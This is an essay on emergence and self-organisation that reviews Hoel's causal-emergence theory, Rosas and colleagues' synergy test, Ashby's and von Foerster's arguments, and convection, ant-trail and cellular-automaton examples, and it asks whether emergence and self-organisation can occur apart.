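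Hoel also presents the theory as a reply to Kim's exclusion argument that macro causes are redundant given the micro level. In the new version, macro levels add to the micro level's causal contribution rather than replace it. But the theory assumes that macro levels reduce to the micro level, so it does not provide the independent causal powers that Kim's opponents wanted. Hoel concedes that causal emergence vanishes if the micro level is fully deterministic and no two states lead to the same next state, but he argues that these conditions could hold only in a closed model of the entire universe, where nobody could intervene from outside.

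### Information that no single part has

In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) use the probabilities of what a system actually does, without interventions. Their theory also does not require coarse-graining the system's states into groups. They call a feature *V* of the whole causally emergent if it provides information about the system's future that no single part provides. "Causal" here means only that the feature helps to predict that future.

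Suppose three coins start in a random arrangement. At each step they land at random, except that the parity of the number of heads (whether it is even or odd) stays the same with probability 0.9. Knowing how one coin landed does not help predict the next arrangement, and knowing how all three landed does not help predict how any one coin will land next. But the current parity provides 0.53 bits of information about the next parity. Rosas and colleagues call this "causal decoupling", because one property of the whole predicts another without predicting any part.

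In their second example, the parity of all three coins determines how the first coin lands next, and the other coins land at random. They call this "downward causation" because the whole predicts what one part will do and no single part can predict it. It is harmless by Kim's standards because the three coins together also determine the result, so the parity needs no power beyond theirs.

The theory relies on a way of splitting mutual information into pieces. Some information is redundant, because several parts each provide it. Some is unique to one part, and some is synergistic, which means that only a combination of parts provides it. Rosas and colleagues prove that a system has a causally emergent feature exactly when its parts provide synergistic information about its future. Researchers disagree about the right formula for the pieces, and the number of pieces grows extremely fast with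 the number of parts. For practical use there is a simpler test:

Ψ = *I*(*V* now; *V* later) − Σ *I*(part *j* now; *V* later).

If Ψ is positive, *V* is emergent. If Ψ is zero or negative, the test is inconclusive, because it subtracts shared information once for each part that holds it. For example, two coins that always match and never change share one bit, which is subtracted twice, so Ψ = 1 − 2 = −1.

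Rosas and colleagues applied the test to three cases:

- **Game of Life.** Two moving or stationary patterns faced each other on a board of 15 by 15 cells, which then ran for 1,000 steps. The feature *V* was the types of pattern on the board, regardless of position. Ψ was 0.58, and *V* predicted almost nothing about single cells.
- **Flocks.** Ten simulated birds flew towards the flock's centre, matched their neighbours' direction and avoided the closest neighbour. The feature was the position of the centre. Ψ was positive only when avoidance was moderate. With strong avoidance the birds scattered and the centre became hard to predict, and with none, single birds predicted it too well.
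- **Brain recordings.** The parts were 64 electrodes on the brain of a macaque reaching for objects. The feature was the position of its wrist, as a trained computer model estimated it from the electrodes. Ψ was 1.275 for a delay of 8 milliseconds, and it stayed positive for delays up to about a fifth of a second.

The Game of Life test is fairly easy to pass, because nobody would expect one cell of a glider to predict how a collision ends. The theory allows a stricter comparison with groups of *k* parts, but the calculation becomes harder as *k* grows.

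A more serious problem is that Ψ can be positive even when the parts do not interact. Suppose two coins lie untouched on a table, each equally likely to show heads or tails. If we know whether they match now, we can predict with certainty whether they will match later, which is 1 bit of information. Knowing only one coin gives us no information about whether they will match. Ψ is therefore 1, and the match even passes the test for causal decoupling. Yet each coin stays as it is, and we can work out whether they will match by predicting each coin separately.

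Averages can have a positive Ψ in the same way. Take 64 independent signals with bell-shaped distributions, each with a correlation of 0.99 between its present value and its next. Their plain average has a Ψ of about 2.1 bits, because its present value predicts its next value well and each signal makes up only a small part of it. So a positive Ψ alone cannot show that the macaque's neurons cooperate. The macaque result may still have a different source, since real electrodes pick up overlapping activity, which tends to lower Ψ. Rosas and colleagues call the analysis a proof of concept and note that each electrode may record a mixture of sources, so the choice of parts affects the result.

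Hoel has a different objection, that mutual information depends on how varied the observed states happen to be. This mirrors the objection Rosas and colleagues make to equal interventions. In a ring of components that each copy the one before, every component completely controls the next, but the mutual information is zero if the ring always starts in the same state. An experimenter could discover this control by setting the components, but not by only watching them. Someone studying brain recordings can usually only watch, so the two measures suit different situations.

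*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026) addresses the difficulty of measuring causal emergence in systems with many parts. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) combines the two approaches by splitting effective information into unique and synergistic contributions. On its account, causal emergence occurs when a coarse-graining absorbs synergistic links between micro variables into single macro variables. This connects Hoel's gain to how the parts work together, but the method still weights interventions equally, and the size of each contribution depends on that choice.

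## What self-organisation is and how it works

Self-organisation is the process of gaining or keeping order without control from outside. Two coins lying untouched on a table can pass a test for emergence, but they cannot self-organise, because no process is under way. It is not obvious what counts as order, as control or as outside. Around 1960 two founders of the subject, W. Ross Ashby and Heinz von Foerster, each argued that, strictly speaking, nothing organises itself.

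### Ashby's argument that no machine changes its own organisation

Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, kept his earlier sense of "organisation", the rule *f* that turns a system's present state *s* into its next one:

next *s* = *f*(*s*).

A system that organises itself would have to change *f*. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* summarises why Ashby thought this impossible:

1. Suppose *f* depends on the state, so that the system follows one rule in some states and a different rule in others. The two together are just one longer rule, which never changes. A thermostat that heats a room below 18°C and cools it above 22°C does not change its rule when it goes from heating to cooling.
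2. Suppose *f* depends on an input *x*. The rule for *s* can then change, but *x* changes it, so the system has not organised itself.
3. Suppose the system includes the source of *x*. The state is now the pair (*s*, *x*), one fixed rule governs the pair, and the first step applies again.

The argument is valid, but it depends on what Ashby meant by "organisation". Berrisford (2017), in *More on self-organisation varieties*, quotes two senses that Ashby distinguished. In the first, which Ashby accepted as "perfectly straightforward", separate parts become joined. In the second, a system changes from a bad way of behaving to a good one. No machine can do that alone, though it can appear to when a second machine alters its rule.

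Ashby's own machine, the homeostat, had a few essential variables that had to stay within limits, as Goldstein explains in an introduction to a reprint of Ashby's paper. If a disturbance pushed them too far, a higher level of the machine reset the connections of the lower level at random. The machine survived if the new connections happened to work. Ashby attributed the improvement to this random resetting, although the lower level would have seemed to correct its own behaviour to someone who watched only that level.

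Ashby also explained how order can appear while the rule stays fixed. He argued, in a passage reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization*, that systems generally go to equilibrium and that most of their states are not equilibria. A system that settles down therefore leaves many states and keeps a few, which amounts to a selection. Shalizi considers this an overstatement, since some frictionless systems pass through nearly all their possible states and never settle. A system that cycles through ten states, for example, keeps returning to all of them and eliminates none. In a system with finitely many states and a fixed rule, selection requires different states to lead to the same next state, as when several L shapes in the Game of Life turn into the same block.

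Shalizi's main objection is that most people use "self-organisation" differently, to mean that a system's states become more organised over time while its rule stays the same. Ashby's argument does not affect this definition, but the definition requires some way to judge how organised a state is.

### Von Foerster on the cost of order

The physicist von Foerster (1960) based his argument on the second law of thermodynamics, according to which the entropy of an isolated system never falls. He considered a system and its environment enclosed together by a seal that lets no heat through. If the system becomes more ordered and its entropy falls, the entropy of the environment must rise by at least as much, and by more if any of the processes involved is irreversible. If the seal instead encloses only the system, the second law applies to the system by itself, so its entropy cannot fall. We could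 redraw the boundary around a smaller region where order did increase, but the same argument would apply to that region, and so on until nothing was left.

Von Foerster nevertheless kept the term, concluding that it has meaning only for a system in close contact with an environment that has available energy and order. By his account, an organism gains order, but the organism and its environment together lose it. A refrigerator similarly cools its contents while warming the kitchen. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System* attributes to him the view that only organisms and their environments together organise themselves, which conflicts with this account.

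To measure the gain, von Foerster borrowed the concept of redundancy from Claude Shannon's theory of information:

*R* = 1 − *H*/*H*max.

*H* is the entropy of the system's states in bits, and *H*max is the largest value it could have with the same set of states. *R* is 0 in complete disorder and 1 in perfect order. If a system has four equally likely states, *H* and *H*max are both 2 bits and *R* is 0. If the probabilities change to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, *H* falls to 1.75 bits and *R* rises to 0.125.

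A system organises itself, on this measure, when *R* grows, which happens when

*H* × (rate of change of *H*max) > *H*max × (rate of change of *H*).

A system can therefore gain order in two ways. *H* can fall while *H*max stays the same, as in the example. Von Foerster credited this to an "internal demon" that changes how likely the various states are. Or *H*max can grow while *H* stays the same, because an "external demon" admits new parts only if they fit the existing arrangement. He saw that pouring sand into a bucket does not qualify, because although more grains mean a larger *H*max, they land anywhere, so *H* grows too.

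Ashby rejected the second way. In a 1961 handout, also quoted by Principia Cybernetica Web, he pointed out that *H*max changes only when someone redefines the system, so he counted only a fall in *H*. This was sensible, because if we add four states that the system never enters to the list of four equally likely ones, *H* is still 2 bits but *H*max rises to 3, and *R* jumps from 0 to 1/3 although the system hasn't changed. But his restriction also excludes real growth, as when a crystal or an embryo adds parts in the right places.

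Von Foerster's best-known example is a shaken box of small cubes with magnetised faces. If every face of every cube has its north pole outwards, the cubes repel one another and no order appears. If half the cubes have one face with the south pole outwards, that face sticks to a cube of the other kind, and almost all the cubes pair up. He calculated that *R* rises from 0 to 1/log₂(*en*), where *n* is the average number of cubes in each small region of the box and *e* is about 2.718. For *n* = 10 this is only about 0.21, and it is less for larger *n*. With a third kind of cube, which has three north faces meeting at one corner and three south faces meeting at the opposite corner, shaking produces an elaborate structure.

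Von Foerster named this principle "order from noise". The shaking supplies energy with no particular direction, and the magnets determine which of the resulting contacts last. He admitted that the example looks trivial once you know about the magnets, but it is useful because it shows exactly where the order comes from.

### Convection cells in a heated fluid

The mechanism is less obvious in a heated fluid layer. The fluid lies between two level plates, and the lower plate is warmer. Warm fluid is lighter than cool fluid, so the layer is top-heavy even while it stays still.

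If a small blob of fluid drifts upwards by chance, it arrives among cooler and heavier fluid, which pushes it up further. This is positive feedback, in which a change leads to more of the same change. Friction with the surrounding fluid slows the blob, however, and heat leaks out of it until it is no longer lighter than its surroundings. The Rayleigh number compares these effects:

Ra = *g* *α* Δ*T* *d*³ / (*ν* *κ*).

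The numerator contains the quantities that drive the motion: gravity *g*, the fraction *α* by which the fluid expands per degree, the temperature difference Δ*T*, and the depth *d*. The denominator contains those that oppose it, the fluid's viscosity *ν* and the rate *κ* at which heat spreads through it. For a wide layer between rigid plates at fixed temperatures, every small disturbance dies away if Ra is below about 1,708. Above that value, some disturbances grow, and the still state is unstable. In a layer of water 5 millimetres deep at room temperature, reaching that value takes a temperature difference of about 1°C. A layer half as deep needs about 8°C, because Ra is proportional to the cube of the depth.

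The instability also sets the width of the cells. Wide cells have to drag fluid a long way sideways, and in narrow ones the rising and sinking streams rub against each other and exchange heat, so the first cells to grow are about as wide as the layer is deep. Neighbouring cells turn in opposite directions. The side walls or some tiny initial disturbance determines which ones turn clockwise, because the physics of the layer is the same for both directions.

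As the flow strengthens, it carries heat upwards and evens out the temperature in the middle of the layer, which weakens the force that drives it. This negative feedback holds the flow at a steady strength.

Keller describes a hexagonal pattern, but fluid between two plates often forms long parallel rolls. The French physicist Henri Bénard saw hexagons in 1900 in thin layers with an open surface, and later researchers found that differences in surface tension drove most of that flow. His hexagons are still a case of self-organisation, but the critical Rayleigh number for two plates does not apply to them.

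Friction constantly turns the fluid's motion into heat, so energy must keep flowing through the layer. Without the heater, the temperatures even out and the cells disappear. Prigogine called such patterns "dissipative structures". A crystal, by contrast, can last a very long time without a supply of energy once it has formed.

The flow of heat also removes entropy from the layer, as von Foerster required. Heat carries entropy equal to its energy divided by the absolute temperature. When 100 joules enter from a plate at 303 kelvin (30°C) and leave through one at 293 kelvin, they bring in 0.330 joules per kelvin of entropy and take out 0.341. The difference is the entropy that friction and the spread of heat produce inside the layer. The same calculation applies to a layer that is too shallow to convect and only conducts the heat. So although the cells need this export of entropy, they form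 because of the instability.

Di Marzo Serugendo, Gleizes and Karageorgos (2006), in *Self-Organisation and Emergence in MAS*, list four requirements for self-organisation that they attribute to Prigogine and his colleagues. At least two components must influence each other, and at least one must grow as a result of another's influence. The system must also take in a large amount of energy and give off disorder, and it must be open to random variation from outside. Convection fits these requirements fairly well, with the flow and the temperature pattern as the components that reinforce each other.

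### Ants on a forked bridge

Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues (1990), in *The Self-Organizing Exploratory Pattern of the Argentine Ant*, showed both kinds of feedback in an ant colony. They connected a laboratory nest to an unexplored area by a bridge that split into two branches of equal length and rejoined. Argentine ants lay pheromone as they explore, not just when they have found food. At first the ants used both branches about equally. Then slightly more ants used one branch, and soon it carried most of the traffic. The busier branch varied from trial to trial.

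The researchers described an ant's choice by a formula. If *A* ants have already crossed by the first branch and *B* by the second, the next ant takes the first with probability

*P* = (*k* + *A*)ⁿ / [(*k* + *A*)ⁿ + (*k* + *B*)ⁿ].

The number *k* measures how much traffic a branch needs before its scent matters, and *n* measures how sharply ants respond to a difference between branches. Values of about *k* = 20 and *n* = 2 fitted the observations.

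A few calculations show how the choice develops:

| Crossings so far (*A*, *B*) | First branch's share so far | Chance that the next ant takes it |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 4 | 60% | 54% |
| 24, 16 | 60% | 60% |
| 60, 40 | 60% | 64% |
| 300, 100 | 75% | 88% |

After ten crossings, the next ant's preference is weaker than the existing lead, so the lead tends to shrink. After a hundred, the preference is stronger than the lead, so the lead tends to grow. When the split is nearly even, the change comes after 2*k* crossings, or 40 in all. The even split is stable before that point and unstable after it, much as the still fluid is stable below its critical Rayleigh number and unstable above it.

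A colony will come to clearly favour one branch only if its ants respond more than proportionally to the difference in scent. With *n* = 1, ants would still prefer the more heavily marked branch, but after 60 crossings of one branch and 40 of the other, the next ant would take the first with a probability of only 57 per cent. That probability would never exceed the leading branch's share of past crossings, and the colony would go on using both branches.

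The scent provides positive feedback, since more ants lay more pheromone and attract still more ants. Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues identify evaporation as the negative feedback. Evaporation matters over longer periods, because without it a colony could not abandon a trail to food that has run out. The formula leaves evaporation out, which is reasonable for an experiment of about an hour. Growth stops in the formula instead because few ants are left to recruit once nearly all of them take one branch.

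A colony can settle on the worse branch. In a related experiment, Simon Goss and colleagues (1989) made one branch twice as long as the other. The colony usually settled on the short branch, because ants that took it finished the trip sooner and so marked it sooner. But when the researchers added the short branch half an hour late, the ants mostly stayed on the long one, because positive feedback had already strengthened the trail there.

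### Entropy or complexity as the measure of order

Order has clearly increased in both examples, but a general test needs a measure. Shalizi and colleagues reject the one many physicists would choose, a fall in entropy. A magnet near absolute zero has very low entropy but hardly any organisation, while living things are clearly organised but never have particularly low entropy. Some biological structures form because total entropy rises. When a protein folds in water, for example, the chain becomes more ordered, but it frees water molecules that had been held in place around it. Shalizi and Shalizi, in *Quantifying Self-Organization in Cyclic Cellular Automata*, add that there are many kinds of organisation and that entropy does not distinguish between them.

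By one proposed criterion, a system has organised itself between two times if its statistical complexity has grown and outside agents did not cause all of the growth. Statistical complexity is the amount of information needed to predict the system as well as possible. It is zero for pure randomness, such as a series of coin tosses. It is also zero when nothing ever varies, because there is nothing to predict.

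Shalizi and colleagues tested this proposal on a cellular automaton that imitates chemical waves. Each cell of a square grid has one of four colours in a fixed cyclic order. A cell moves to the next colour if at least *T* of its eight neighbours have that colour, and otherwise stays as it is. They ran 30 simulations for each value of *T* from 1 to 4, starting from random grids of 300 by 300 cells.

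To estimate complexity at each moment, they recorded every cell's immediate past and future, including only the neighbours that could influence it or that it could influence one step later. They then sorted these pasts into causal states. Complexity is higher when there are more states and the cells are spread more evenly among them.

| *T* | What the grid eventually does | Rank by complexity |
|---|---|---|
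| 1 | Cells cycle through the colours in small, uncoordinated patches | 4 |
| 2 | Rotating spiral waves fill the grid | 1 |
| 3 | Waves form, collide and break up | 2 |
| 4 | Solid blocks of colour stop changing | 3 |

In every case complexity rose from about zero to a plateau. Judging by eye, the researchers had expected spirals to rank first and colliding waves second, but could not say which of the other two was more organised. For *T* = 3 complexity fell slightly before levelling off, because spirals began to form and then broke up, and their debris got in the way of new ones. Shalizi and Shalizi had found the same general pattern on grids of 100 by 100 cells with ten runs each.

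Counting the cells of each colour would not have revealed this self-organisation. The rule and the random start both treat the four colours alike, so each cell is equally likely to have any colour at every step. Its entropy stays at 2 bits, and von Foerster's *R*, applied to single cells, stays at 0 while spirals fill the grid. *R* could detect the spirals only if its calculation included how neighbouring cells are related.

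The agreement with intuition is encouraging, but it covers one family of automata and rests on how the patterns looked to people. The two measures also conflict when a system becomes perfectly uniform. If a disordered magnet cools until all its atoms point the same way and stay there, *R* reaches 1 while statistical complexity returns to zero. Whether the magnet has organised itself therefore depends on whether "order" means regularity or structure.

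### Order and organisation

Lawhead (2015), in *Self-Organization, Emergence, and Constraint in Complex Natural Systems*, argues that order and organisation are separate properties and that researchers routinely confuse them. Order, in Lawhead's sense, is a feature of a system's current state, and a highly ordered state has low entropy. Organisation concerns how the system can change. An organised system has many regular patterns of change at different levels of description, and each pattern limits what the others allow.

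A crystal is highly ordered but has little organisation, because it responds to most disturbances by staying as it is. The same is true of uniform, very low-entropy hydrogen gas. An ant colony that a mechanical digger has just torn open is disordered but still highly organised, because the scattered ants keep their different roles and ways of responding to one another, which will shape what they do next.

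This explains why entropy alone is a poor guide, and it is consistent with a system that never varies having zero complexity. But Lawhead doesn't say how to count the patterns or how many levels are enough. The distinction also implies that a crystal growing from a solution would gain order without much organisation, although many writers treat crystal growth as a standard case of self-organisation. It is one if "order" can mean regularity, as in von Foerster's measure.

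### Control and the boundary of the system

Lawhead compares a child's brain, which becomes organised as the child grows up, with a hypothetical copy that scientists build atom by atom. The two are equally organised, but only the child's brain organised itself. The child's surroundings shape the brain, and the brain increasingly shapes those surroundings, because children seek out what interests them. The copy has almost no influence on the machines that assemble it. Self-organisation therefore depends on how a system became organised, so nobody could detect it by examining the finished brain.

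Lawhead also states the criterion in terms of feedback loops inside the system, and the two versions sometimes give different results. Convection cells arise from a feedback loop within the fluid, but the fluid has little influence on a heater whose temperature the experimenter holds fixed. The internal-feedback version works better for such simple cases.

A system can be influenced from outside without being controlled from outside. Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues contrast ants, whose order comes from their own behaviour, with Prigogine's systems, whose order comes from external pressure. This contrast overstates the difference. The experimenter decides whether the fluid convects, but an evenly heated plate does not impose a pattern of cells on the fluid, whereas a plate with hot and cold strips would impose a pattern.

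Many real inputs lie between an even plate and a striped one. When an input has structure of its own, Shalizi and colleagues cannot yet say how much of the rise in complexity comes from the input. They suggest, among other things, replacing the input with noise that has similar statistics and seeing how much the rise changes. This test would distinguish the even plate from the striped one, but it would be hard to apply to a child's upbringing.

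Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues report two definitions of self-organisation from a European forum on software agents, which are programs that act on their own. In strong self-organisation, a system changes its organisation without any explicit central control, internal or external. In weak self-organisation, central control or planning inside the system produces the change. These terms are unrelated to weak and strong emergence.

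The ants on the bridge are a case of strong self-organisation, since no ant directs the others. One of the software methods in the same survey seems to be a case of the weak kind. A group of mobile objects elects a leader, which calculates the group's centre and sends that position to the others. They then form a circle by moving until they are a set distance from the centre. The leader does not place each object, but they all depend on its calculation. If we draw the system's boundary to exclude the leader, the rest of the group no longer organises itself even in the weak sense.

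In Ashby's homeostat, similarly, the lower level does not reorganise itself, because the higher level resets it. The two levels together are weakly self-organising, even though Ashby was right that one fixed rule governs the pair. The weak sense is useful for engineers, but it is broad enough to include any firm whose director rearranges its departments. Most interest in self-organisation concerns the strong sense.

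### Whether the label depends on the description

Gershenson and Heylighen, in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* (2003), go further and argue that self-organisation is a way of observing systems and not a class of systems. Their main evidence is a system with four micro states, *a*₁, *a*₂, *b*₁ and *b*₂. At first their probabilities are 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4. Later they are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. An observer can describe the system by its micro states or group them into pairs in different ways:

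| Description | Entropy before | Entropy after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four micro states | 1.72 bits | 1.97 bits | rises |
| *a*₁ with *a*₂, and *b*₁ with *b*₂ | 1 bit | 0.97 bits | falls |
| *a*₁ with *b*₁, and *a*₂ with *b*₂ | 0.72 bits | 1 bit | rises |

If self-organisation is defined as a fall in entropy, the system organises itself according to the second description but becomes disorganised according to the other two. A more realistic example is a swarm whose members start at rest, scattered at random, and then gather. The entropy of their positions falls because they are more concentrated, while the entropy of their velocities rises because the velocities, which were all zero, now differ.

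They also give a general condition for when entropy can fall. It depends on the sum, for each state, of the probabilities of moving into it from every state, including itself. If the sum is exactly 1 for every state, entropy can never fall, as in the ring of ten states, where each state has one predecessor. If the sum is above 1 for some states, the system tends to collect in them, and entropy can fall if the system starts out spread widely enough across states. Any system with an attractor that draws in other states has some sums above 1. The condition makes Ashby's idea of selection more precise.

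From this they infer that any dynamical system can count as self-organising if someone describes it suitably. Even a gas that spreads evenly through its container would qualify if we call the even state "ordered". The calculations are correct, but they support a narrower conclusion. Once someone has chosen the variables and the measure, whether order increases is a fact about the system, and the swarm's positions do become more concentrated. Calling the even state of a gas "ordered" changes the meaning of "order", not the level of description. They also consider only entropy and purpose, and say little about control. A swarm whose members each follow a radio signal to the same spot would show the same fall in positional entropy.

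Gershenson and Heylighen suggest choosing the description that leaves the least uncertainty about the next state given the present one. By itself, this rule would select a useless description that merges all states into one, since the next state would then always be certain. The rule must also require the description to keep whatever the observer wants to know, such as where the members of the swarm are.

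## Whether emergence and self-organisation can occur apart

Emergence and self-organisation happen together when a scattered swarm gathers, because the swarm becomes more ordered and also gains a density and an outline that no single member has. A system that had an emergent property without having organised itself would show that the two concepts are different, as would a system that organised itself without gaining an emergent property.

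### The rival positions

Those who treat the two ideas as virtually interchangeable expect to find no system that shows one without the other. They can point to the microbes and small animals in soil, which together break down dead plants and release nitrate, phosphate and carbon dioxide for new growth. No single organism recycles a forest's nutrients, and nothing directs the population from above. But examples of systems that show both, however many, do not rule out a system that shows only one. The argument is also partly circular if we identify emergence by "bottom-up" organisation, because that test already includes much of the idea of self-organisation.

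Many definitions overlap in this way. Anderson (2002), in *Self-Organization in Relation to Several Similar Concepts*, describes self-organisation as a process in which system-level patterns arise spontaneously and solely from interactions among a system's subunits. Many complexity researchers would accept that as a definition of emergence. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) defines emergence as the existence of global structures without central coordination, which sounds like self-organisation.

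Other writers hold that self-organisation implies emergence but not the reverse. A table in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) pairs types of emergence with mechanisms, and marks the combination of self-organisation and merely nominal emergence as conceptually inconsistent. *Putting Natural Time into Science* (2019) treats self-organisation as one kind of emergence, in which molecules of air form a cyclone or people form a town. Another kind occurs as a system loses free energy, the energy available to do work. Both kinds occur at once in some chemical mixtures, where the molecules react to form new products while the mixture as a whole forms spirals.

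Goldstein, by contrast, makes emergence depend on self-organisation. Goldstein defines emergence as something that arises during self-organisation and lists four things it requires: self-organisation, nonlinearity, conditions beyond equilibrium, and attractors.

Francis Heylighen, who wrote with Gershenson about when to call a system self-organising, comes close to this view in *Why Emergence and Self-Organization are Conceptually Simple, Common and Natural* (2025). He describes self-organisation as the mechanism behind emergence. Components meet at random, and most of the combinations they form fall apart, but a few are stable and last. The components of a stable combination can no longer act independently, and the whole has properties that they lacked. For example, sodium and chlorine are both dangerous on their own, but together they form table salt.

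Corning considers whether emergent effects can come only from self-organisation, and answers "emphatically not". Earlier in the same article, Corning reports the view of others that emergence "is what 'self-organizing' processes produce".

Some writers hold that emergence and self-organisation can each occur without the other. Shalizi says so in *Self-Organization* and adds that the link between them is "fairly subtle". De Wolf and Holvoet give the fullest argument. Cisneros (2023) repeats their conclusion in *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* and cites them for it, which shows that the claim has found acceptance but adds no evidence.

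*Ten Questions about Emergence* suggests that emergence and self-organisation might occur apart because self-organisation concerns the border between a system and its environment, whereas emergence concerns the relation between levels. This distinction helps keep the concepts separate, but it does not show that either can occur without the other. A triangle's sides differ from its angles, yet a triangle with three equal sides always has three equal angles. Only examples can show whether emergence and self-organisation are independent.

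### De Wolf and Holvoet's definitions

De Wolf and Holvoet are computer scientists who work on software made of many interacting programs, called agents. They wanted engineers in their field to stop using "emergence" and "self-organisation" as synonyms, and they drew their definitions from a wide survey of the literature.

A system exhibits emergence, on their definition, when it has "coherent emergents at the macro-level that dynamically arise from the interactions" of its parts, and these emergents are new relative to the parts. An "emergent" can be a property, a behaviour, a structure or a pattern. They list eight characteristics of emergence. The right-hand column below checks each against the pressure of a gas that has long been at rest in a closed box:

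| Characteristic | What it requires | Does the pressure have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Micro–macro effect | The actions of the parts produce something at the macro level | Yes |
| Radical novelty | No part contains an explicit representation of the global behaviour | Yes |
| Coherence | The parts are correlated and form a lasting unity | Doubtful, since the molecules move almost independently |
| Interacting parts | The parts affect one another and do not merely act side by side | Only weakly |
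| Dynamical | The emergent appears over time, as a new kind of behaviour | No |
| Decentralised control | No single part directs the whole | Yes |
| Two-way link | The emergent influences the parts in turn | Doubtful |
| Robustness and flexibility | The emergent survives the loss or replacement of single parts | Yes |

De Wolf and Holvoet define self-organisation, by contrast, as an adaptive process in which a system builds up its own structure and keeps it, with nothing outside in control. It has four characteristics:

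- **Increase in order.** The system's behaviour becomes more structured in space, in time or in function. De Wolf and Holvoet accept a rise in statistical complexity as one way to measure this.
- **Autonomy.** The system may receive data from outside, but not instructions about what to do next.
- **Adaptability.** The system copes with changes and keeps up its organisation by itself.
- **Dynamics far from equilibrium.** Something must keep happening in the system, because changes keep disturbing the structure.

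Both lists include "dynamical" and some form of robustness, but robustness means something different on each. A flock shows the robustness of an emergent when it survives one bird replacing another. An ant colony shows the robustness of self-organisation when it finds a new route after someone blocks the old one.

De Wolf and Holvoet also require the order to promote a function, so a system can have too much order as well as too little. This requirement makes sense in engineering but is too strict for natural systems, because the convection cells in a heated fluid are a standard case of self-organisation and serve no function.

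### Emergence without self-organisation

De Wolf and Holvoet's main example of emergence without self-organisation is a gas in a stationary state, which they take from Shalizi's work on how thermodynamics emerges from the mechanics of molecules. They identify the gas's volume as the emergent property and attribute it to attraction and repulsion between the molecules. The molecules keep changing places, but the amount of structure stays the same, so the gas is not organising itself.

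Volume is a poor example of an emergent property. The walls of a closed box fix the volume of the gas inside, and a single molecule in the box would eventually move through the same space. A molecule also has a volume of its own, just as a brick has a mass. Temperature and pressure are better examples. Temperature describes how energy is spread over very many molecules, and a single molecule exerts no steady pressure because it strikes the walls only now and then.

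Even so, the stationary gas doesn't fit De Wolf and Holvoet's definition. They write that an emergent is a new kind of behaviour that becomes possible at a certain time, and compare its appearance to that of a new attractor. Nothing new becomes possible in a gas that has always been at equilibrium. They could reply that the pressure "arises" at every moment from the motion of the molecules, which is a reasonable sense of the word but not the one in their own list.

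Ryan distinguishes between having an emergent property and the event in which one appears, and this resolves the difficulty. The stationary gas has an emergent property, but none is appearing. If "emergence" means the event, the gas is not an example of emergence without self-organisation, and we need a system in which an emergent property appears while order does not increase.

A gas can provide such an example if it starts differently. Suppose all the molecules in a box set off in parallel, at the same speed, towards one wall. At first they strike only that wall and then the one opposite, so the gas has no single pressure. Molecules bouncing back then collide with others still on their way, and both scatter. Soon the molecules move in all directions at many speeds, the pressure is the same on every wall, and *pV* = *NkT* holds. This common pressure has arisen over time from the interactions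 of the parts, with no one in control. But the orderly parallel motion has gone and the entropy has risen, so by von Foerster's measure the gas has lost order. The example is dynamical, as demanded, and still shows emergence without self-organisation.

Kistler considers pressure in an ideal gas merely resultant rather than emergent. Pressure also seems to pass Wimsatt's tests for an aggregative property, since the molecules' contributions to the average force on the walls add together. The case for emergence without self-organisation would therefore be weak if it rested on gases alone.

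Designed objects make a much stronger case for emergence without self-organisation. Heylighen gives the example of a car. Its weight is the sum of the weights of its parts, but no part has a maximum speed or a fuel consumption, and these depend on how the parts fit together. Heylighen says explicitly that a designer imposed this arrangement from outside. Corning also uses the example of a car. A modern car has some 15,000 to 20,000 parts, which are no more than their sum when they lie in a heap and become a car only when someone assembles them in a very precise way.

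An even simpler example in Heylighen's article is a yellow object behind a sheet of blue glass. The glass filters out the redder part of the yellow light that the object reflects, so what comes through looks greenish. The pair has a colour that neither part has, but the parts did not organise themselves, because someone put the glass there.

So Heylighen's own examples show that emergence does not require self-organisation. Heylighen's claim is better understood as one about origins: wholes that nobody designed have usually come about by self-organisation. A car's maximum speed is a property of the car, which did not organise itself, even if its engineers and their industry are products of evolution and of societies that did. Heylighen makes a related point when asking where a designer of the natural world would have come from, but a designer and the thing designed are different systems.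 Similarly, a brain that scientists built atom by atom, as Lawhead imagines, would have whatever emergent properties a normal brain has without having organised itself.

De Wolf and Holvoet also describe a system whose interacting parts make the whole behave chaotically, switching constantly between many kinds of behaviour. They count the chaos as emergent but deny that the system organises itself, because the chaos promotes no function. If self-organisation doesn't require a function, then whether the system organises itself depends on whether its order increased as the chaos set in, and a chaotic system can have a good deal of structure.

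### Self-organisation without emergence

For the opposite case, De Wolf and Holvoet look for systems that gain order by themselves but lack one of the characteristics on the list for emergence. They describe three:

1. Every agent has a model of the global behaviour that the group has to achieve. The behaviour is then explicitly present in the parts, so it is not new.
2. A single agent directs the others and therefore needs a plan of the whole. The group may choose a different leader when another agent becomes more suitable, but it still follows a plan.
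3. Every part is essential, so the loss of one stops the whole from working.

Whether a group following a shared plan can show emergence depends on what "new" means. Suppose 20 robots each carry a drawing of a circle and take up their places accordingly. Each robot represents the circle, but no robot is circular or forms a circle alone. The circle is therefore emergent on the simple view that an emergent property is one the whole has and the parts lack. De Wolf and Holvoet can deny this only because they also require that no part represent the global pattern. Ryan's remarks on templates give them some support, since the drawing is itself a circle and the robots merely make a larger one. This defence does not work for behaviour that a plan describes but does not itself have, such as lifting a heavy beam together.

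It is also unclear whether these robots organise themselves. If a programmer wrote the plan and loaded it into each robot before they began to move, much of the order came from outside. De Wolf and Holvoet exclude control instructions from outside but do not say whether that includes instructions given in advance. Shalizi regards the general problem of distinguishing self-organisation from organisation by something else as unsolved.

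The choice of a leader can itself be a decentralised process. Suppose five agents stand in a ring and have the numbers 3, 8, 1, 6 and 4. At each step, each agent passes the largest number it has seen so far to its neighbour on the right. After four steps all of them know that the largest number is 8, and the agent with that number becomes the leader. No agent knew the result beforehand, and having exactly one leader is a property of the group. The election therefore looks like self-organisation with emergence, and only what the leader does afterwards fits De Wolf and Holvoet's description of self-organisation without emergence.

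Their requirement that an emergent survive the loss of any one part is the least convincing, because a fragile system can still have properties that its parts lack. Ryan's Möbius strip can lose its one-sidedness when a single triangle is removed, yet one-sidedness is among the clearest emergent properties.

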